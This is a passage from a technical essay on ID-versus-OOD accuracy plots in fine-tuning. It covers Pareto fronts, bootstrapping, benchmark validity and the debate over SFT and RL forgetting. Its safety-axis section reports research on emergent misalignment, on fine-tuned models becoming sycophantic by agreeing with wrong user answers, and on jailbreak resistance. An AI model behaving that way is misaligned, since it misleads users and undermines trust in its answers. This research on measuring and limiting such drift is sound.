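| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits from a later period as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
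| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues marked the epochs with the best ID and the best OOD accuracy in each run on arXiv and Waterbirds. Like the points on a front, these two epochs look like a trade-off whenever they differ. In a run of ten epochs with unrelated ID and OOD accuracies, they would differ 90% of the time. The evidence for a trade-off therefore has to come from how far apart the marked points are and how consistently the epochs between them follow the same pattern.

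### Studies that keep only the best ID models

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have missed inverse relationships because of how they selected models. One study trained different image networks for the same large number of epochs and compared the OOD accuracy of only the models with the best ID accuracy. Its results could not have included a model with slightly lower ID accuracy but much better OOD accuracy.

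Another study introduced an OOD dataset and tuned every method for ID accuracy. All the methods reached 98% to 99%, and the study reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. With such a narrow range of ID accuracies, even a strong relationship in either direction would have been hard to see.

Keeping only the Pareto front biases the plot toward showing a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. It removes every checkpoint that another checkpoint beats on both, so the only pairs left are those that appear to trade one for the other. To find out how the two are related, researchers need to look at all the checkpoints, including the dominated ones.

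### What would count as evidence

A fall in OOD accuracy is good evidence of a trade-off if it happens while ID accuracy rises, is larger than the paired error, and recurs across seeds. Researchers should choose the two training steps to compare before looking at the test scores, because a peak picked for its high score is partly due to luck. They can then calculate the change in both accuracies for each run and check whether the average change is large compared with the variation between runs.

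Xu and colleagues' robot models come close to meeting this standard. X-VLA's losses on the disturbances it wasn't fine-tuned for average 5.4 pp across the three seeds. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from 1.4 to 9.3 pp, but it excludes zero. OpenVLA-OFT's gains average 2.3 pp, with an interval from a loss of 1.0 pp to a gain of 5.6 pp. These intervals reflect only the variation between seeds. Each model's three changes are measured from the same score before fine-tuning, so an error in that score would shift all three equally.

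Even a result like X-VLA's applies only to one way of training one model, and the loss may still be avoidable.

### Bootstrapping the front

Researchers can also estimate how secure each checkpoint's place on the front is. The bootstrap does this by creating many imaginary tests from the real one. Miller considers it unnecessary for a plain average, because the formulas above already give the standard error, but allows it for more complicated quantities. Front membership is one of these, since it depends on the scores of all the checkpoints at once. The steps are:

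1. For every checkpoint, record which ID and OOD questions it got right.
2. Draw a new ID test of the same size at random from the ID questions, allowing repeats, and do the same for the OOD test.
3. Score all the checkpoints on these same two tests, which keeps the comparison paired, and find the front.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and count how often each checkpoint is on the front.

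If the questions come in groups, step 2 should draw whole groups. If there are several seeds, it should draw whole runs as well, and the count then applies to a training step instead of a single saved model.

The invented run from the start, with its base model and five checkpoints, shows what the result might look like. Suppose the paired standard error between any two checkpoints is 1.2 pp on both tests. A normal approximation then gives these shares:

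| Point | ID and OOD accuracy (%) | On the original front? | Share of resampled fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40, 60 | No | About 0% |
| Checkpoint 1 | 55, 64 | Yes | 78% |
| Checkpoint 2 | 66, 62 | No | 20% |
| Checkpoint 3 | 72, 63 | Yes | About 100% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 75, 57 | Yes | 98% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 74, 55 | No | 24% |

These shares aren't the probabilities that a checkpoint is truly on the front. The resampled tests reuse the observed answers, so a checkpoint that was lucky on the real test will usually do well on them too. A low share also doesn't prove that a checkpoint is worse than the others. If 20 checkpoints were equally good, each would have only an 18% chance of being on the front of a new pair of tests.

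We can also use the same resampled tests to check for a trade-off more directly, by counting how often the checkpoint with higher ID accuracy also has lower OOD accuracy. In this run, checkpoint 4 has higher ID and lower OOD accuracy than checkpoint 3 in about 99% of the resamples. For checkpoint 3 compared with checkpoint 1, the figure is only 80%, so that apparent trade-off could easily be noise.

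## What does the out-of-distribution axis measure?

OOD accuracy depends on how the test data differ from the training data. They can differ in many ways, and researchers usually test only one or a few. A different choice can raise or lower every checkpoint's OOD accuracy and change which checkpoints are on the front. By contrast, adding more questions from the training source would make ID accuracy more precise without changing what it measures.

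Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a Big Transfer model on ImageNet and measured its effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. The model lost its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places, and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. The model and its ImageNet accuracy were the same in all three comparisons. Someone who tested only on ImageNet-V2 would conclude that fine-tuning had erased the benefit of pretraining.

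*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* gives a starker example. The language model OPT-30B was fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another. It then scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, which covers more kinds of writing. On PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it scored 49.7%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

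With the effect of ID accuracy removed, accuracy on two OOD tests could rise and fall together during one model's training and move in opposite directions during another's. Neither model size nor training set explained the difference. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since each model had only three runs.

### Four kinds of test

Researchers use "OOD accuracy" for scores on at least four kinds of test, and a fall means something different on each.

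| Kind of test | Example | What changes | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected test set | ImageNet-V2 | Details of how people gathered the images | The model fits quirks of the original collection |
| Shifted population | Camelyon17 | The hospital | The model depends on things that vary between hospitals |
| Set built to break a misleading cue | HANS | Word overlap stops indicating the answer | The model relies more on word overlap |
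| Unrelated task | Banking77, after training on date questions | The questions and the possible answers | The model has lost an earlier ability or stopped using it |

Test data can come from a shifted population without breaking the misleading cues in the training data. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a set of images for testing such cues, distinguishes between the two kinds of change. In the satellite collection WILDS-FMOW, the test images date from several years after the training images, but the test doesn't reverse the training cues. Waterbirds has a misleading link between bird and background, but no new kind of setting.

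### What Banking77 measures

Six questions about dates contain no information about why customers write to a bank, so a model trained on them has to sort the bank's queries with abilities it already had. For this model, the Banking77 score mostly measures how well it retains those abilities, although Wang and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how well learned features generalise to unseen domains. However, both tasks require choosing an option from a list, so fine-tuning could raise the score just by teaching the model to name an option and stop.

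Wang and colleagues' score is the share of queries the model classifies correctly, so it can't distinguish between the possible causes of a fall. The model may have become worse at telling similar queries apart. It may have stopped following the instruction and started replying to the customer instead of labelling the query. Or it may recognise the right label but answer with a single letter, as it might have learned to do for the date questions.

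Counting the invalid answers would help. Here is an invented example.

| Model | Correct label | Wrong label | No valid label | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 35% | 5% | 63% |
| Checkpoint | 45% | 25% | 30% | 64% |

OOD accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, but the checkpoint is as accurate as the base model when it gives a valid label. This suggests that the model has become worse at following the format or instructions, although the queries that still get a valid label might be the easier ones. A better check is to compute the probability the model assigns to each of the 77 labels and take the highest, so that every answer is valid. If the score recovers, the model can still recognise the right label. Testing a prompt that spells out the required format would then show whether clearer instructions fix the problem.

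### Tests of misleading cues disagree

Even tests with the same purpose can rank training methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published results for methods meant to reduce reliance on misleading cues. Each score was accuracy on the group of examples where the model did worst. The best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++, another image collection, and scores on the two were negatively correlated across methods.

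Bell and colleagues then set three requirements for such a test. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the test should agree most with tests that pose a similar difficulty. They measured that difficulty with:

K = log(probability of the correct answers under a reweighted model / the same probability under an ordinary model)

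Both probabilities are for the worst group. The reweighted model gives examples from small groups more weight in training, which discourages it from using the cue. A high K means the cue causes much of the difficulty. K was 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, so the cue was not the main difficulty in NICO++, and the two tests largely measured different things. Another collection, ImageNetBG, failed all three requirements. An ordinary model's accuracy varied little across its groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds.

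Bell and colleagues suggest finding the test whose K is closest to that of one's own data and using the method that does best on it, rather than averaging over every available test. In their results, similarity was a helpful but unreliable guide. The method chosen this way beat the one with the best overall average on six of eight datasets, but by at most 2.2 points. It did worse on the other two, once by 3.6 points.

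Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a shift will reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue. Under those conditions, ID and OOD accuracy no longer follow the usual straight line. Most of the leading OOD datasets they checked still showed the line, so they concluded that these datasets are probably unsuitable for testing reliance on such cues. Even if both accuracies rise during training, the model may still be learning a misleading cue that the OOD test doesn't penalise.

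Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues checked this directly for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025). They measured how much each of several models trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, relied on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to the question's words in the passage. For each shortcut, they split the ID questions by whether the shortcut could solve them and measured the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. They then ranked the models by this drop and compared that ranking with the ranking from each test. In the table, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

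| Test | Agreement with the shortcut ranking |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD, the ID test | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were much worse at exposing shortcuts than the ordinary ID test. One likely reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD itself, so a checkpoint that learned such a shortcut could improve on both axes. But a model trained on TriviaQA relied on them about as much, and TriviaQA was the best test of the five, so shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also distort the scores.

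### What an average can hide

Testing on several OOD sets helps, but averaging the scores can hide a sharp drop in accuracy on one of them. All figures in this invented run are percentages.

| Point | ID accuracy | Law | Science | Coding | Instruction following | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 60 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 66 | 56 |
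| Checkpoint 2 | 75 | 62 | 66 | 64 | 36 | 57 |

If the vertical axis shows the OOD average, checkpoint 2 dominates the other two points and is alone on the front. But its instruction-following score is about half the base model's, and if the axis shows that score instead, all three points are on the front. The average also depends on which tests it includes. Without the coding test, the three averages would be 56.7, 57.3 and 54.7, and checkpoints 1 and 2 would both be on the front.

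Plotting the lowest score would reveal the collapse, but that score would usually come from the hardest test. Showing each test's change from the base model separately is safer.

A single test set can hide the same problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on images from a hospital system absent from the training data. Across all 71,433 OOD images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, it was −0.60, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on most of the OOD images. In a set of wildlife photographs, the overall correlation was 0.89, but it was −0.77 on about 1,000 images, including partly hidden animals and infrared shots.

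An algorithm chose these subsets to make the correlation as negative as possible, so it was bound to find some with a negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. The subsets also varied in size. In PACS, a collection of photographs and drawings, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

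### What accuracy leaves out

A single OOD score does not show which questions a checkpoint answers correctly. Two checkpoints that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly could have as few as 20 correct answers in common. Andreassen and colleagues found that models with high effective robustness correctly classified 10% of the examples that no other model in their comparison got right.

Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two checkpoints are both right 70% of the time, but one is 95% confident in every answer and the other is 70% confident, so only the second is well calibrated. If a hospital sends every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor, the doctor will review all of the second checkpoint's answers and none of the first's, even though 30% of the first's are wrong.

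Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a separate ability. If an animal classifier receives a photograph of a teapot, none of its labels is correct and it should flag the picture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied this ability in 56 image classifiers with the same architecture and ImageNet training images but different training methods. They tested 21 detectors, which score how familiar an input is from a trained model's outputs or internal values, on eight OOD collections. Their main measure was the chance that a random ID image gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD one.

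Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy up to the original model's 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. The decline is slight, but it contradicts the common assumption that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The results varied by detector, and one showed no decline.

### When nobody knows what was in pretraining

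An OOD test is supposed to contain data unlike the training data. When image models trained only on ImageNet photographs, researchers could be fairly sure that a test made of sketches met this condition. Models trained on billions of images from the web have probably seen many sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on subsets of LAION, a collection of web images, that excluded the styles used in the OOD tests. They found that a significant part of CLIP's usual performance on these tests was explained by training images in the same style as the test. They conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalisation.

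The problem is harder to check in language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tried two methods of detecting test questions in the pretraining data of OPT and OLMo2. The results were mostly inconclusive, although they suggested that the models had not memorised the tests outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but searching them directly was too demanding.

Banking77 came out in 2020, before LLaMA2 and Qwen2.5, so its queries and labels could have been in the pretraining data of both models. A drop in Banking77 accuracy during fine-tuning might mean that the model lost answers it memorized in pretraining. The comparison with the base model would still measure retention, but it would be weak evidence of how the model handles new material. Questions written after the pretraining data were collected would test that better.

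### Safety behaviour as the second axis

The vertical axis can also show how safely a model behaves. Fine-tuning can weaken safe behaviour even when the training data are harmless, as in Ren and colleagues' maths runs. Researchers measure it in several ways:

- **Refusal** is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so the test should include harmless requests as well.
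- **Jailbreak resistance** is how often the model still refuses when someone disguises a harmful request. The score depends on which disguises the researchers try.
- **Alignment on unrelated prompts** is the share of acceptable answers to general questions after narrow fine-tuning. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, models trained only to write insecure code also gave wildly misaligned answers on other subjects.

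In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) plotted alignment against task performance for seven methods of limiting such side effects. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave bad advice on medical questions but behaved normally otherwise. "Task performance" was therefore the share of medical answers that were misaligned. The bad medical advice was a controlled stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and scores below 80 counted as misaligned because the base model's answers never scored that low.

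Each method could also use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing them into the training data did not prevent misalignment on general questions, and giving them enough extra weight to prevent it lowered task performance. A penalty on KL divergence from the base model worked better:

loss = task loss + β × KL divergence from the base model on the example prompts

A larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. The curves in these plots come from varying settings like β, so they compare training runs, not checkpoints within one run. The penalty gave the best results of the seven methods, but a trade-off remained. The comparison may be unfair to mixing, because some of the example answers were not very well aligned. Mixing teaches the model to copy those answers, whereas the penalty only keeps it close to the base model.

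In the other experiment, Gemma-2b-it learned to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and the model confirmed it. The model got better at maths but also began to agree with wrong answers. Azarbal and colleagues counted such agreement only on questions the model could answer correctly without a suggestion, so that they would not mistake ignorance for flattery. The 95% intervals were wide, so the ranking of methods is less certain here.

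Examples of the model correcting users helped mainly on similar subjects. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented the problem on questions about that subject. A safety test that resembles the protective examples will therefore make a method look safer than it is on other subjects.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) splits each weight update into a part that affects alignment and a part that serves the task. This reduced the drift in safety behaviour by 40–50% compared with ordinary LoRA, and task accuracy was as good or better in 87% of cases. The paper concludes that there is no fundamental trade-off between safety and task accuracy. Its figures show that some of LoRA's drift was avoidable, but at least half of it remained.

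Safety scores can also depend on training that came before the plotted run. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI model should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values, depending on the documents. A result for one base model may therefore not hold for another, even with the same fine-tuning data.

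Later training can change the scores too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact. The behaviour lasted longer if the model had learned it before fine-tuning began, or if the training data included some of the model's own answers. Two checkpoints at the same point on the plot could therefore differ in how long their safe behaviour survives further training, and researchers would have to train and retest both to find out.

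## Can the plot show that one training method is better than another?

If one method's front lies above another's, the first method produced the better models in those experiments. The difference may not be due entirely to the method, because the results also depend on the learning rates, batch sizes (how many examples go into each update) and number of runs the experimenters chose. In a dispute about forgetting in language models, some researchers found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) destroys earlier abilities while reinforcement learning (RL) preserves them. Others repeated some of the experiments with gentler SFT settings, and most of the damage disappeared.

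### The case for reinforcement learning

Shenfeld and colleagues gave SFT and RL the same prompts and trained dozens of models with each method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL reward depended only on whether the model succeeded. SFT needed full worked answers, which for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models.

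To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following. They tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. With RL, accuracy on these earlier tasks hardly changed as the models improved on the new one. With SFT it fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT models kept some of their earlier ability at moderate new-task accuracy, then lost it quickly as they approached the highest scores.

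Shenfeld and colleagues explain the gap by how far each method moves the model's answers. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one question is:

KL(base ‖ tuned) = the sum over all answers y of p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) is the probability the base model gives to answer y, and p(y) is the probability after fine-tuning. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows when answers the base model often gave become rare. Suppose a base model uses two equally correct wordings, each half the time. The divergence is 0.02 if fine-tuning changes the split to 60/40 and 1.61 if it changes the split to 99/1, although accuracy is the same in both cases. The team averaged the divergence over questions from the new task, so they needed no data from the old tasks.

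RL makes the model's own successful answers more likely, so it tends to keep wordings that were already likely. SFT moves the model towards whatever wording the example answers use. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting model. However, the proof uses KL in the opposite direction, from tuned to base, and real neural networks generally don't meet its conditions.

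The team tested the idea on a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify pictures of digits and of clothing. It was then trained further on the digits alone, with any label of the right parity counted as correct, so "8" was accepted for a picture of a 4. Across SFT and RL runs, a quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in the loss of accuracy on clothing (R² = 0.96), while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

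They also built an "oracle" set of SFT labels, the fully correct labels closest to the base model's own answers. If the base model labeled a picture of a 4 as "4" 40% of the time, "8" 20%, other even digits 20% and odd digits 20%, the oracle would drop the odd digits and scale the rest up to 50%, 25% and 25%. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. So even in these experiments, whether SFT forgot more than RL depended on which labels it was trained on.

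### A second comparison, and a claim about learning rates

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new task was instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). Forgetting was the average loss on the tasks the model had not trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, in percentage points. A negative loss is a gain.

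| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

RL dominates SFT on MMLU and Countdown. On IFEval neither dominates, because SFT learned more of the new task.

Chen and colleagues attribute RL's low forgetting to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model produces as it trains. In most cases, RL forgot roughly as little without its usual KL penalty as with it. SFT also forgot little or nothing when the team had the model write new training answers at the start of every epoch.

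They found KL to be a weaker guide to forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For the smallest Llama on MMLU, SFT on another model's answers produced a higher KL than SFT on its own earlier answers (48.4 vs. 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 vs. 34.6 pp). Pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation, since the SFT models' KL values were around 800 to 1,250 on Countdown and below 62 on the other two tasks.

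SFT might forget less at a lower learning rate, so Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the model's own earlier answers at rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, for 2 and 10 epochs. At the lower rate, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. They concluded that SFT typically needs a high learning rate to do well, and that this often causes severe forgetting.

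### The same experiments with gentler settings

Nirmit Joshi, Nathan Srebro and Eran Malach challenged this conclusion in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. Their clearest example uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the ToolUse task, in which the model must choose the right software calls and fill in their arguments. The scores are percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Model | ToolUse | Average on six earlier abilities |
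|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| SFT, learning rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| SFT, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |

Someone who tuned SFT only for ToolUse would pick the higher learning rate. The lower rate, with smaller batches, scored 1.03 pp less on ToolUse but lost 9.27 pp less on the earlier abilities. The ToolUse test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 pp is one question. The loss at the higher rate was mostly in instruction following, which fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, and coding, which fell from 64.0% to 47.4%.

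Joshi and colleagues then reran four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task followed by the change in average accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT, higher rate | SFT, lower rate | RL | Not dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 | SFT at the lower rate |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 | All three |
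| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 | RL |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 | All three |

RL looks far better at retention in every row when compared only with the higher-rate SFT runs, but it dominates SFT in only one of the four rows when the lower-rate runs are included. Part of SFT's lead over RL in the first row is within the noise, because RL's MMLU gain had a standard deviation of 3.9 pp across seeds.

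Both models learned more on MMLU at the lower learning rate, which contradicts the claim that SFT needs a high one. The claim holds up better on IFEval, where the lower rate reduced the larger model's gain by 4.4 pp and the smaller one's by 1.6 pp. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, from 128 to 16 in three cases and to 32 in the other. With the number of epochs fixed, batches of 16 give eight times as many updates as batches of 128, so a model can still learn enough at a low learning rate.

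There is some doubt about the learning rate used in the original experiments. *Retaining by Doing* reports 0.000005 for its larger models, but the released training script has 0.00005, so Joshi and colleagues used that value for their higher-rate runs. The difference matters because Joshi and colleagues' larger Llama lost only 1.6 percentage points after training on IFEval at 0.000005. Their runs at 0.00005 reproduced the heavy forgetting, so the script is probably the better record of what Chen and colleagues did.

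*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that low learning rates partly prevent forgetting, and infers that limited model capacity can't be the only cause.

### Self-distillation after the same tuning

Joshi and colleagues' main comparison was between SFT and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that Shenfeld and other co-authors proposed in 2026. SDFT learns from example answers, as SFT does, but in the model's own words:

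1. The model answers a question without seeing the example answer.
2. A second copy of the model, the teacher, does see the example. It gives its probabilities for each next word along the answer the first copy wrote.
3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow those of the first copy.

For each method, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings with the highest sum of new-task gain and change in earlier abilities. They measured nine earlier abilities this time, including two kinds of safety behaviour. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are in percentage points.

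| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| ToolUse | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Neither method dominates in chemistry, and the two are nearly level on ToolUse. On the bar exam, SDFT is clearly ahead on both measures, and it was ahead again with a 14-billion-parameter model. When Joshi and colleagues allowed at most 3 percentage points of forgetting, SDFT could gain 18.5 points on the bar exam and SFT 7.3.

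SDFT also kept more of the earlier abilities across a wider range of learning rates, but poorly chosen settings still increased forgetting. When the team chose SDFT's bar exam settings by new-task accuracy alone, that accuracy rose by another 0.1 pp and forgetting rose by another 3.1 pp.

The comparison has weaknesses. ToolUse had only 97 questions, so the team had to use the same ones to choose settings and to report results. Many of the bar exam test questions reword training questions, so those scores partly measure recall. SDFT also has an extra setting, how quickly the teacher follows the student, so the team tried 42 combinations of settings for SDFT and 21 for SFT. This gave them more chances to find a good combination for SDFT.

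### What survives of the first claim

Joshi and colleagues' experiments cover only part of the earlier evidence:

- From the paper that introduced SDFT, they reran ToolUse, chemistry, and chemistry followed by ToolUse, all on Qwen2.5-7B.
- From *Retaining by Doing*, they reran MMLU and IFEval on two Llama models. They left out Countdown because the released example answers had no written reasoning, and they did not rerun the Qwen models.
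- From *RL's Razor*, they did not rerun the comparison of RL and SFT on Qwen2.5-3B, or the robot task.

The original fronts from *RL's Razor* therefore still hold, and a lack of gentle SFT settings can't easily explain them. Shenfeld and colleagues tried 80 combinations of SFT settings: five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009, four batch sizes from 16 to 128, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two epochs. These include the learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 16 that worked well on ToolUse. For RL, the paper lists only 10 combinations, although its main text describes dozens of models for each method.

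The two teams' results conflict more directly on chemistry. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that high accuracy came with substantial forgetting at every size. Joshi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its chemistry score, from 33.9% to 68.6%, and lost 1.4 percentage points elsewhere. They trained it with a learning rate of 0.00003 and a batch size of 16, both of which are in the earlier team's list. The teams tested earlier abilities differently, and their example answers may have differed too, but it is unclear whether either difference could explain such a large gap. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they tuned only for the new task.

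Other work on small models supports the view that RL and SFT differ. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares them using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and science questions. RL preserved more of the base model's circuits (groups of internal components that carry out particular tasks) and caused less forgetting, but it learned the new task more slowly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a reason why correct example answers can do harm. In a simple linear model, SFT learns the examples' style as well as their content, and fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. Idealised RL avoids this if it starts with no preference among equally correct answers.

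On-policy methods often retain more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT does, and they are less likely to do serious damage when the settings are poorly chosen. In the reruns with the smaller Llama, RL still caused 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points less forgetting than the gentler SFT. The evidence no longer supports the stronger claim that SFT reaches high accuracy only by losing earlier abilities.

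### How the search shapes the front

The front in a plot depends on both the method and the settings the researchers tried. Extra runs can improve a method's front but cannot worsen it, because a dominated point leaves the front unchanged and any other new point improves it.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracies of their runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 pp. If the first method is run 10 times and the second 80 times, the best run of the first will be about 3.1 pp above the average, and the best run of the second about 4.9 pp above it. A reader who compared only the best runs would conclude that the second method is 1.8 pp better, although the difference came entirely from the number of runs.

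The same thing happens on two axes. If all 90 runs are independent and equally good, each has the same chance of being on the combined front, so the method with 80 runs will supply 89% of the front's points on average. If Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model per listed combination, the difference in the number of runs favoured SFT, but RL still did better.

However, the number of runs is a poor measure of a search's quality. Eighty runs at learning rates that are all too high may be less useful than three at sensible ones. Chen and colleagues' low-rate test used only two rates, ten times apart. The gentler setting that worked for the 1-billion-parameter Llama used a rate between those two, 0.00002, and smaller batches.

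Giving every method the same list of learning rates isn't necessarily fair either. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, searched for the best settings for seven methods of adapting an image classifier. On CIFAR-10 they chose a learning rate of 0.0005 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, so a list that suited one would have handicapped the other.

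The number of checkpoints has a similar effect. A method with 50 saved checkpoints per run has more chances to reach the front than one with 5, and is more likely to include a brief peak in OOD accuracy. Extra checkpoints help less than the same number of extra runs because neighbouring checkpoints are so alike. In-context learning involves no training, so it contributes one point per prompt rather than a trajectory.

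Researchers can correct for some of this afterward. If one method has 80 runs and the other has 10, they can draw 10 of the 80 at random many times and compare the two fronts each time. Planning an equal budget from the start is better, as is widening the search whenever the best setting is at the edge of the range. The budget could be measured in runs or computing time. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT, so with equal computing time SFT would get almost twice as many runs.

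### Why a mid-run checkpoint isn't a finished shorter run

A plot of checkpoints seems to show what would have happened if training had stopped earlier. That is only partly true, because most training runs lower the learning rate as they go. A common schedule follows a cosine curve:

learning rate at step t = ½ × maximum rate × (1 + cos(πt/T))

T is the planned length of the run. Halfway through, the learning rate is half its maximum, but in a run planned to end at that point, it would have fallen to zero. Both models have trained for the same number of steps, but only the model from the shorter run has had the final period of small updates in which accuracy usually improves.

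Portes, Blalock and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates* when they wanted to plot accuracy against training time. Training a separate ImageNet classifier for 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 epochs takes 1,008 epochs in total. Sampling checkpoints from one long run takes less compute, but the intermediate checkpoints are worse than finished models would be.

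Their solution was a single run of 512 epochs in which the learning rate repeatedly fell to its minimum and jumped back up. Each cycle was twice as long as the one before; cycles of equal length didn't work. They recorded accuracy at the end of each cycle, when the learning rate was lowest. For ordinary training, these accuracies were on average within 0.1 pp of those from separate runs. They were about 0.4 pp too low with two techniques that change the training labels or blend the training images.

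Portes and colleagues measured only ImageNet accuracy, so their results don't show how the final small steps affect OOD accuracy. Those steps could raise both accuracies, or raise one and lower the other. A late change in OOD accuracy may come from the falling learning rate instead of the extra examples, so someone who wants to know whether shorter training gives a better balance should run the shorter schedule to its end.

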